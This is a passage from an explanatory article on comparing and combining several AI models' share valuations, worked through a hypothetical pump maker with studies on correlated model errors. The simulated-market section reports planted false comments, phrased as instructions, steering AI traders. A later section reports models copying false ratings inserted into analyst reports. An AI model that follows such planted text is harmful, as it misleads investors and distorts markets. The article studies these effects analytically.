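Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk published no error rates because these depend heavily on the request, the model and chance. Their list therefore shows where errors occur, but not how often. They saw fewer failures in January 2026 than in April 2025, though problems remained in all four groups. They also describe a "fluency trap", in which readers miss wrong numbers because the explanation reads well.

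### The procedure

The following steps separate what an investor can settle from what needs judgment.

1. Fix the question, the date and the horizon. "What is one share worth today, on this year's earnings without one-off items, using information published by 30 September?" leaves much less room than "What is this share worth?"
2. Collect the outputs separately, in new chats, with at least two runs per model. Ask each model to give every input with its date and source, and to show the calculation before the conclusion.
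3. List each claim that moves the conclusion. At a multiple of 18, a difference of $0.10 in earnings per share moves the fair value by $1.80, so it belongs on the list. A dispute over the year the company was founded doesn't.
4. Mark which outputs assert each claim, which deny it and which omit it. A model that leaves out a lawsuit has not denied that there is one, and may change its valuation when the investor mentions it.
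5. Check each claim at its source. Open the citation too, since models sometimes invent references or misread real ones.
6. Recompute every conclusion with the corrected inputs, in a spreadsheet or on a calculator.
7. State what remains, with its size in dollars and the assumption or weight it comes from.

For the source check, an investor can use the same ranking that Luo and colleagues gave their agents: regulatory filings first, then the earnings release, then presentations and supplements, then the transcript of the earnings call. Before calling a claim wrong, the investor should check that the claim and the source refer to the same company, period, definition, accounting basis, units and part of the business. When people reviewed 200 of the contradictions that the software had reported, they upheld 188. Most of the other 12 involved a mismatched period or metric, such as a quarterly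 figure checked against full-year evidence, or evidence too weak to contradict the claim.

Disagreement is a good way to decide what to check first. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses two models this way and queues the cases where they differ for a person to compare with the official source. It also warns that agreement isn't enough to close a case, since both models may have missed the same thing. An investor should therefore also check undisputed claims on which a large part of the valuation depends.

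A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which side is right. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, about 30% of scores had a stated confidence of exactly 0.80, and models agreed slightly less when both were confident than overall.

### Working through the pump maker

Models A, B, C and D valued the pump maker at $100, $90, $70 and $117. Suppose the investor lists the claims behind these figures in the following table.

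| Claim | A | B | C | D | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings are $5.00 a share | Asserts | Asserts | Asserts | Denies ($6.50) | The accounts show $6.50, including a one-off gain of $1.50 |
| The company made a gain on selling a factory site | Omits | Asserts | Omits | Omits | True |
| One customer brings in 30% of sales | Asserts | Omits | Asserts | Omits | True |
| Orders will keep growing for five years | Asserts | Omits | Denies | Omits | No source can settle it |

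Model D's $6.50 earnings figure is in the accounts, so an investor who checked only for false facts would accept it. The problem is that Model D defined earnings to include a one-time gain of $1.50 from the sale of a factory site. Multiplying the whole $6.50 by 18 treated that gain as if it would recur every year, which added $1.50 × 18 = $27 to the fair value. Without the gain, Model D's valuation is $5.00 × 18 = $90, the same as Model B's.

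| | Before the correction | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model D's fair value | $117 | $90 |
| Mean of the four models | $94.25 | $87.50 |
| Mean compared with the $85 price | +10.9% | +2.9% |
| Highest minus lowest | $47 | $30 |

One line in the accounts removes almost three-quarters of the apparent upside. Model D's "buy" also goes, because at $90 its valuation supports a "hold" like Model B's, and the ratings no longer lean towards buying. (The company did make the gain, so an investor might add $1.50 to the value once. It would then have to go on all four valuations, and the differences between them would stay the same.)

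The order of the corrections matters when two inputs differ. Before the correction, Models D and C were $47 apart, with different earnings and different multiples. One way to split the gap is to value the extra $1.50 at Model D's multiple and the four extra points of multiple at Model C's earnings:

(1.50 × 18) + (4 × 5.00) = 27 + 20 = $47

Another is to use Model C's multiple and Model D's earnings:

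(1.50 × 14) + (4 × 6.50) = 21 + 26 = $47

Both are correct, yet earnings account for most of the gap in one and less than half in the other. The investor can avoid this problem by first correcting anything that has a right answer. Models D and C then differ by $20, all of it due to the multiple.

The $30 difference between Model A and Model C also comes entirely from the multiple, since both use earnings of $5.00 and their multiples are six points apart. The claims table suggests two explanations. One is a different assumption about the future, since Model A's forecast has orders continuing to grow and Model C's doesn't. The other is the risk from the large customer, which is in both analyses but may be given more weight in Model C's.

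The investor can separate the two by asking both models again, in new chats, with the same growth forecast written into the request. If their multiples were then 18 and 16, the gap would have shrunk from six points to two, so about $20 of the $30 difference would have come from the growth forecast and $10 from something else, probably the weight given to the customer. Running each model a second time would show whether the shift was larger than run-to-run variation. The investor would still have to decide which forecast to believe, but "will orders keep growing for five years?" is an easier question to investigate than "is it worth $100 or $70?"

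### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Looking for a cause in this way relies on the reasons models give, which may not be what produced their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without special access to how it reached that prediction. The explanation may be coherent but misleading.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations carry information by having other models predict its behavior with and without them. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong. Explanations are therefore useful evidence, though they fall well short of a reliable account.

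Investors can test a model's stated reason for its conclusion. If Model A's stated reason for a multiple of 20 is order growth, the investor can repeat the request with lower growth. If the multiple is still 20, it did not depend on order growth.

### When a summary replaces the filing

Two models may also disagree because they worked from different shortened versions of the same document. Investors often paste in a summary to save time, and a model may shorten a long attachment on its own. In the Spanish study, DeepSeek often failed to read entire filings and oversimplified them in its summaries.

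*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026), which shares several authors with *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested how summarizing documents affects an investment decision. The study used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which management explains the results, and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from S&P 100 companies. A model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then read either the original or the summary and judged whether it pointed to a next-quarter return above 5%, below −5% or in between. A flip means that the most likely of these three answers differed between the original and the summary.

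Because a model can change its mind without any summary, the researchers also had the deciding models read the originals again.

| What the deciding model read | Flips, filings | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' summaries merged into one | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
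| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an audit against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The plain summaries could be accurate in every line and still change the decision because of what they left out. Context, such as caveats, comparisons and offsetting bad news, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the plain summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had flipped a decision, 37% of the decisions returned to the original. When they added the same number of random or routine facts instead, only 16% to 19% did.

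For the audit, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each wrote a summary of the original with instructions to keep the context. An AI agent looked for claims on which the summaries differed, searched the original for the relevant passages and chose the summary that overstated less. For a Lockheed Martin earnings call, one summary described Golden Dome, a US missile-defence programme, as part of the "main new upside". The agent chose the other, which kept management's warnings that the programme's value was not yet quantifiable and that older programmes might still cause losses. Gemini's decision was neutral when it read either the original or the chosen summary, but bullish when it read the rejected one.

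The instruction to keep caveats accounted for most of the improvement on filings, cutting flips from 31.5% to 21.2% with a single model. The further drop to 19.5% was too small to distinguish from chance. An investor who has to use summaries should therefore start by asking for the caveats, and go back to the filing when two summaries support different decisions. The models making the decisions were small, and no people took part. A flip means the decision based on a summary differed from the one based on the full document, which may itself have been wrong.

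### Could another model do the reconciling?

If an AI agent can check two summaries against a filing, an investor might reasonably leave the whole comparison to another model. The summary study gives this some support, since no person took part in the audit. On earnings calls, the agent's choice produced 3.7 percentage points fewer flips than a random pick between the same two summaries. On filings, the advantage was only 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

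But about one decision in five still flipped after the audit, compared with 6% or 7% from rereading alone. The agent focused on points where the two summaries differed, so it could easily miss a caveat missing from both. It also wasn't allowed to edit the summaries. When Lee and colleagues let it do so in early trials, the edits tended to remove context and make the decisions less faithful to the source.

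The way a model adjudicates between conflicting answers makes a large difference to its accuracy. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) looked at mathematics problems on which only a minority of the answers were right. On a set of school-level problems, a model simply asked to judge the answers found the right one 6.7% of the time, while a system that examined the evidence where the solutions diverged found it 65% of the time. On a set of competition problems the gap was much smaller, with 73% for the simple judge and 82% for the other system. Valuations have no answer key, but the same lesson applies to wording the request. Asking "Which earnings figure matches the accounts, and on what page?" gives the model something to look up, whereas asking "Which of these four reports is best?" invites it to side with the majority.

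Even a careful lookup can miss a change of meaning. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) tested 14 agents on whether a news item was new and might move a share price. In one case, a company had changed its profit margin target from "around" 20% to "up to" 20%, which turned the target into a ceiling. Eleven agents matched the company, period and number to an earlier announcement and treated the news as old. None of the 14 gave the experts' full assessment. A reconciling model that made the same mistake would report that the two documents agree.

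Models can still do much of the work, such as drawing up the table of claims, finding the passages and running the calculations in code. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found that asking a model to review its own output often exposed errors such as impossible averages. But a model may also acknowledge a mistake and then keep using the wrong figure, so the investor should check the corrected number.

Investors have the least reason to hand the comparison to another AI model when the disagreement is about growth forecasts or how much weight to give a known risk. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* suggests that agents have become much better at building valuation models than at judging how to use them. If a fifth AI model finds that $1.50 of the pump maker's earnings came from a factory site, the investor can confirm it in the accounts. But its estimate that the company should trade at 17 times earnings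 would only give the investor another multiple to explain.

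## What agreement between models is worth

Once the investor removes the factory gain from Model D's earnings, Models B and D both value the pump maker at $90, and all four models put earnings at $5.00 a share. Microsoft suggests that users of its Model Council can choose an answer "with higher confidence." That holds only if agreement like this is good evidence, which depends on how the models came to agree.

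### The argument from agreement

The case for trusting agreement has two premises:

1. Each model is right more often than chance.
2. The models' errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

Models that agree are probably right if they are independent and each does better than chance. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces this reasoning to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which shows that under these conditions a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

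Suppose four models each predict the direction of a share price correctly 60% of the time, and a rise and a fall are equally likely. If their errors are independent, all four are right with probability 0.6⁴ = 13.0% and all four are wrong with probability 0.4⁴ = 2.6%. When they agree, they are therefore right 13.0 ÷ (13.0 + 2.6) = 83% of the time, compared with 60% for a single model.

The improvement can vanish if the models' errors are not independent. If the four models always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still right only 60% of the time. Agreement can even mislead when each model is right less than half the time. Four independent models that are each right 45% of the time will be right in only 31% of the cases where they all agree.

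### Are the models better than chance?

How much agreement between models is worth depends on what they are asked. In Intelligent Alpha's benchmark, ChatGPT was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time, well above a coin toss. The evidence that models can predict share returns is much weaker.

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave a range of models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for a rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. Hu and Zhao then compared the ratings with the shares' later performance, classing about 30% of outcomes as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. Most models were right 32% to 34% of the time, and so were the analysts. Picking a rating at random would have done as well, and answering "neutral" every time would have been right about 40% of the time.

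If that is typical, an investor learns very little from four matching "buy" ratings, however independent the models are. Four matching earnings forecasts are more promising, provided they don't all come from the same source.

### Conclusions, reasons and copied facts

Two models can reach the same conclusion from entirely different inputs. If one values a share of the pump maker at $5.00 × 18 = $90 and another at $4.50 × 20 = $90, the match is a coincidence, because they use different figures for both earnings and the multiple. If the first model's earnings figure and the second's multiple are right, the share is worth $100. If the second model's earnings figure and the first's multiple are right, it is worth $81.

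Agreement between models is worth more when they use different methods. If one model values a company by multiplying its earnings and another adds up what a buyer would pay for its factories, patents and order book, a bad multiple can't explain why both arrive at $90.

After the correction, Models B and D agree on their reasons too, since both use earnings of $5.00 and a multiple of 18. But both may have taken the multiple from the same web page about listed pump makers.

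The $5.00 is a clearer case of copying. The accounts show what the pump maker has earned, but the valuation also depends on its future earnings. Suppose that all four models took the $5.00 for future earnings from the company's guidance, the forecast its management publishes. The investor then has one forecast repeated four times, and it comes from people with an interest in the share price. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this situation, in which experts' opinions depend on one another because they share information.

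If the guidance is too high and the company earns $4.75, as the investor estimated at the start, all four valuations are too high by between $3.50 and $5.00. Correcting them lowers their mean from $87.50 to $83.13, or from 2.9% above the $85 price to 2.2% below it. Comparing the four outputs would not reveal the problem, because they all contain the same figure. The investor can find it by asking each model for its source and counting the guidance only once.

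### How much averaging helps when models err together

Copying is an extreme case of correlated errors, which are mistakes that several models tend to make together. A short calculation shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of an average.

Take *N* equally good models. Each model's valuation misses the true value by an error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of *s*² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so

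variance of the average = [N s² + N(N − 1) r s²] ÷ N² = s² [(1 − r)/N + r]

The first term in the last bracket shrinks as the investor adds models. The second doesn't, so the variance never falls below *rs*².

For independent models, the variance of the average would be *s*² divided by their number. Finding the number of independent models that gives the same variance as the correlated ones produces the effective number of models:

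effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) r)

This idea is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models' rough numerical estimates and credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish.

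For the pump maker, we assume that each model's error has a standard deviation of $20 and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6. If the errors were independent, the error in the mean of the four valuations would have a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √4 = $10. With the correlation, its variance is 400 × (0.4 ÷ 4 + 0.6) = 280, which gives a standard deviation of about $16.70. The four models are therefore equivalent to 400 ÷ 280, or about 1.4, independent ones. With a hundred models of the same kind, the standard deviation would still be about $15.50.

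The investor can't see this from the valuations, because the gaps between models reflect only the errors they don't share. Under the same assumptions, the expected variance between the four valuations is *s*²(1 − *r*) = 160, a standard deviation of $12.6. The corrected valuations of $100, $90, $70 and $90 happen to have that spread. An investor who assumed independence would divide $12.6 by √4 and conclude that the mean was accurate to about $6, when its error is nearly $17.

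The formula assumes that all models are equally good and all pairs equally correlated, which is only roughly true. It also leaves out constant bias. If every model values every company 5% too high, the correlation doesn't reflect this, and the investor has to add that error to the rest.

### Measured correlations

Researchers can measure correlated errors when they know the right answers. Kohli tested nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with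 an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers to a request was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were much less accurate, and their errors were less correlated.

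The table adds results from *SynthAVE* (2026), in which models checked product descriptions for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which they forecast real events. The last column applies each correlation to a group of four models.

| Study | Models or judges | Correlation of errors | Count as | Four would count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
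| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, newest models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

(*The Oracle's Fingerprint* itself gives about 1.3 for its three models, but the formula gives 1.2.)

None of these tasks is share valuation. Forecasting is the most similar, and it has the highest correlation, so the correlation of 0.6 assumed for the pump maker is plausible. But nobody has measured the correlation for fair value estimates.

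### Seven models making trades

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied correlation in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Each model decided how much to buy or sell, and the researchers averaged five answers per scenario.

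A sensible trader buys when the price is below fair value, so models that do this will trade alike for a good reason. To remove this source of agreement, the researchers fitted each model's trades to the gap between price and fair value and kept only what the gap didn't explain. They then correlated these remainders for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by users' votes in Chatbot Arena. The regressions explained 58% and 47% of the variation between pairs. Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference.

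The correlation also limited how much averaging could reduce risk. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging more models could never bring that below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.5, so even a very large group of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent models.

These results are less certain than they look. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect six data points. The finding about providers rests on even less data. The experiment used seven models, while the appendix lists eight, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three pairs from the same provider. The two measures of capability also rank some models very differently. For example, GPT-5.4 nano is second from the bottom of the eight on MMLU-Pro but third from the top in Chatbot Arena.

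Other studies differ on whether models from different companies are less correlated than models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Choosing models from different companies is still sensible, but an investor can't assume that the models' errors will be independent.

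### When the shared information is false

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share over 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after about two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one AI model and the rest bought and sold at random.

When the models received an accurate but noisy signal of the true value, the price stayed closer to that value as the share of AI traders grew. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Acting alike helped here because the traders had good information.

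The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's information in each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower figure. With only AI traders, the average gap grew to between five and seven times the gap in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with every time when the comments were neutral.

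The simulated market had one share and simple trading rules, and because each run used copies of a single model, it can't show how four different models would behave together. The false comments were also instructions, so part of the effect may have come from models following them. Still, the simulation suggests that an investor who pastes the same bearish article into four chats and gets four recommendations to sell may have learned only that the article was persuasive.

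### Could the models agree because they are right?

A defender of agreement can reply that good models ought to agree, just as two accurate thermometers show the same temperature. Agreement alone would then be no reason to suspect a shared mistake.

This reply works against evidence that models give similar answers, but not against evidence that they make similar errors. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues counted only the cases where a model was wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) did the same with legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so models with the right answer were often outvoted.

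Hard questions that everybody gets wrong explain only a small part of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent models would have achieved. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with finer groups.

The reply is stronger against Ross and colleagues, because their remainders aren't necessarily errors. If two models both buy less when a share is volatile, their remainders will be correlated even though both decisions may be sensible. The researchers acknowledge that this part of a model's behavior can be well reasoned.

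When models agree on a live valuation, an investor can't tell whether they share an insight or an error, because the true value is unknown. But earnings forecasts can be checked against reported results. The investor can save each model's forecasts for 20 or 30 companies and, a few months later, see whether the models missed in the same direction on the same companies.

### How this fits with wide disagreement

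Models can disagree widely and still err in the same direction, so the large gaps between AI providers that Cheng and colleagues measured on news headlines don't rule out correlated errors. The corrected valuations of the pump maker differ by up to $30, but if the true value is $60, all four are too high.

The studies also measured different things. Correlation shows whether models' scores rise and fall together from one case to the next, whereas spread between providers includes constant differences in their scores. If one model always scores 20 points higher than another, the two are perfectly correlated even though they are far apart in every case.

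The studies also tested models under different conditions. Ross and colleagues gave their models a fair value and other market data, then averaged five answers, which removes much of the run-to-run variation and so tends to raise the correlation. The headline study used one answer to one line of news, mostly from small models from 2024. If correlation does rise with capability, an investor who moves to better models should expect to see fewer disagreements, but the drop wouldn't prove that the remaining errors have cancelled out.

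### Copying a rating from the document

Investors can accidentally make models agree through the documents they supply. The reports in Hu and Zhao's study averaged about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and each report's first sentence stated the analyst's rating. The researchers gave the models each report as written, then without that sentence, and then with a false rating in its place.

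GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst for 94.6% of the reports when it could see the analyst's rating and 87.4% when it couldn't. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small open-weight model, matched the analyst for 78.0% with the rating visible and 57.3% without it. The rest of the report still argues for the analyst's view, so the high agreement without the rating isn't surprising. Analysts are seldom negative. Of the 8,868 reports, 72% were bullish and only 26 reports were bearish.

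The false ratings are better evidence that the models were following the label. GPT-5 adopted the false rating for 34% of the reports and GPT-4 for 49%, with a range of 11% to 60% across all the models. When GPT-5 saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst on fewer than 13% of the reports, so the false label must account for at least 20 of the 34 percentage points.

If four models read the same analyst's report and all say "buy", the investor may be seeing the analyst's opinion repeated four times. When Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence that contained strongly opinionated words, accuracy rose slightly, from 33.6% to 34.2% for GPT-5 and from 34.2% to 36.5% for Qwen3-8B, a small model. The best model reached 37.7%, still below the 40% it would have scored by always answering "neutral". An investor can do something similar by deleting ratings and price targets before pasting in a report,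 or by supplying the company's filings instead.

### The pull of well-known companies

Models can also share a bias because they learned from similar text. *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (CFA Institute, 2026), an opinion article by Toghrul Aghbabali, a doctoral student in finance, argues that large, heavily traded and much-discussed companies dominate that text, so models may be more confident and more optimistic about them. One of the article's examples, a small industrial company with improving profit margins that few analysts cover, resembles the pump maker. A model might treat such a company too cautiously just because people have written little about it. If all four models treat the pump maker this way, their average will be too low, and their agreement will make the low figure look reliable.

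Lee and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism, which they call a popularity effect, though they couldn't tell from their score whether the models favored large companies. Hiding the company's name is a more direct test. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), a model used figures on valuation, growth, quality and payments to shareholders to rank the 20 most attractive value investments among about 500 large US companies, both with the names visible and with them hidden. On average, only 13 of the 20 companies appeared on both lists, although the figures were the same. The researchers also rescaled the figures, because a company's size and industry are often enough to identify it.

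An investor can try this on the pump maker by removing its name and replacing dollar amounts with ratios. If all four models give higher multiples when they can't identify the company, they probably shared a bias against it.

Shared leanings matter for the market as well as for one investor's estimate, because they can lead to crowding. Crowding occurs when many investors hold the same shares for the same reasons, so many may want to sell at the same time. Aghbabali cites his own research with two colleagues, which found that investors increasingly traded in the same direction after ChatGPT's release. Cheng and colleagues found more buying and more selling, but this was after news on which the models had disagreed, so both findings can be true.

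### Choosing models that err differently

Lowering the correlation between models can help more than adding models. Two models with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, the effective number rises toward 1.67 as the investor adds models but never reaches it.

Forecasting research supports looking for models that make different mistakes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, combined forecasts of real events and found that extra forecasts from the same or similar models added little. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less correlated with those of other leading models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a system that learned to weight 15 models gave more weight to those with unusual errors. The weights were almost unrelated to each model's individual accuracy.

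However, an unusual model isn't always worth adding. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the small models' independence doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made a lot of mistakes, and the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Giving models different evidence can also make their agreement more informative. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that giving each agent its own part of the evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving all of them the same material. For the pump maker, one model could work from the company's filings, another from competitors' results and a third from data on orders for industrial equipment. This departs from the earlier advice to give every model the same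 documents, which was meant to show whether the models themselves disagree.

### How people respond to a panel of AI advisers

Investors can also give agreement between models too much weight. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each of the 348 participants made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether a person described in US data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

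Participants gave their own answer, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 64% of the time on average, and each adviser was right 70% of the time.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the tasks. On income, participants with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On dating, the typical participant improved from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

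The level of agreement among the advisers had a much larger effect. The table shows how often participants with five advisers abandoned their first answer when the majority contradicted it.

| Split among five advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous advice also made people abandon correct answers. On the income task with three advisers, participants whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers contradicted them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them.

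When one of the five advisers disagreed with the other four, people's accuracy improved on all three tasks. When the advisers split three to two, accuracy didn't improve on any task, and people's confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks. Some participants said disagreement between the advisers confused them. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational style, which had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed their advice.

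The tasks were short, none involved investments, and most participants were online workers in Asia. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, rather than language models, and GPT-4o only wrote their explanations. The researchers deliberately chose trees that made different predictions, and when all of them agreed they were usually right, so it usually made sense to follow them. An investor's four models may share far more of their errors, in which case they will agree more often and their agreement will be weaker evidence. Like the investor who wrote down $76 for the pump maker, the participants had recorded their own answer before seeing any advice, and most of them still dropped it when every adviser disagreed with it.

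## Where the investor should place their own estimate

The investor valued the pump maker at $76 a share before reading the models' output. After the correction, the four models' estimates are $100, $90, $70 and $90, and the share trades at $85. The rule the investor uses to combine these figures determines whether they conclude that the share is worth more or less than its price.

| Rule | Estimate | Compared with $85 |
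|---|---|---|
| Follow the most trusted model | $70 to $100, depending on the model | −18% to +18% |
| Take the models' mean | $87.50 | +3% |
| Take the models' median | $90 | +6% |
| Weight the models and the investor by expected accuracy | About $82.8, on the assumptions below | −3% |
| Keep one's own estimate | $76 | −11% |

### When each rule works

Following one model makes sense if it is clearly more accurate than the others on this kind of question. In the study of Colombian law, the best single model beat the majority vote of all 15, but the researchers had an answer key to identify it. Suppose, as before, that each model's error has a standard deviation of $20 and that any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6. Relying on Model A alone then beats taking the mean only if the standard deviation of Model A's error is below about $16, a fifth smaller than the others'. If the errors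 follow a normal distribution, the investor would need roughly 50 checked valuations to tell a difference of that size from luck, and the developer will probably have replaced Model A by then.

The mean is a good choice when the investor has no strong reason to prefer one model, because it cancels some of the errors that the models don't share. But one absurd figure can badly distort it. If Model D had misplaced a decimal point and valued the pump maker at $1,170 instead of $117, the uncorrected mean would have been $357.50, while the median would have stayed at $95.

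The median has the opposite weakness. Suppose Model C alone finds evidence that orders are collapsing and cuts its valuation from $70 to $30. The mean falls from $87.50 to $77.50, but the median stays at $90. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, found little consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate. The choice matters less after the investor has checked the outputs, since the checks should have removed the decimal-place errors.

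Weighting by expected accuracy requires the most information. It works well when the investor knows how large each source's errors tend to be and how much those errors overlap. If the investor has guessed at these, the answer can look precise but be wrong.

Investors should keep their own estimate unchanged when it rests on important evidence that the models didn't have. Always keeping it would waste whatever the models found, while dropping it whenever several models contradict it would waste the investor's work. Writing the estimate down before seeing the models' answers preserves it, because people's estimates tend to drift towards an AI answer once they have seen it.

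### The range and its midpoint

The corrected valuations run from $70 to $100, but the true value may lie outside that range. If the models' errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all four would miss on the same side with probability 2 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5%, so the range would contain the true value 87.5% of the time. If the errors were also normally distributed but had a correlation of 0.6, that would fall to about 53%.

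A confidence interval comes from a procedure designed to cover the true value at a stated rate, such as 95%. The range of four outputs has no such rate unless the investor knows how the errors are related. Adding another model can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, even if the new model improves the estimate.

The midpoint of the range, $85, happens to equal the market price. It depends only on the highest and lowest estimates and leaves out the two estimates of $90. If the investor consulted a fifth model and got $130, the midpoint would rise to $100. The midpoint is therefore not a neutral compromise, because it depends on which models the investor chooses to consult.

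### Weighting two estimates

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out in 1969 how to weight two forecasts so that the combined forecast has the smallest possible error. Their method assumes that neither forecast is too high or too low on average.

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the error in the models' mean, σ₂ that of the investor's error, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If the models' mean gets weight *w* and the investor's estimate gets 1 − *w*, the combined error has

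variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight on the models:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and each estimate's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance.

Combining forecasts helps most when their errors tend to offset each other. In an example from the Economics Network's teaching page *Forecast Combination*, two forecasts have error variances of 2 and 12, and their errors have a correlation of −0.6. Giving the better forecast a weight of 0.75 brings the combined variance down to 0.77. Investors can't count on this, since forecasts usually draw on overlapping information. Wang and colleagues point out that, because of this overlap, errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth.

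For the pump maker, we assume that the investor's error has a standard deviation of $20, the same as a single model's. As calculated earlier, the models' mean has an error variance of 100 if their errors are independent and 280 if their errors have a correlation of 0.6.

| Assumption | Weight on the models' mean | Combined estimate | Standard deviation of the combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models independent of one another and of the investor | 80% | $85.2 | $8.9 |
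| Correlation of 0.6 between models | 59% | $82.8 | $12.8 |
| The same, and a correlation of 0.5 between the investor's error and that of the models' mean | 67% | $83.7 | $15.6 |

In the second row, for example, the weight on the models is 400 ÷ (280 + 400) = 59%, so the estimate is 0.59 × 87.50 + 0.41 × 76, or about $82.8.

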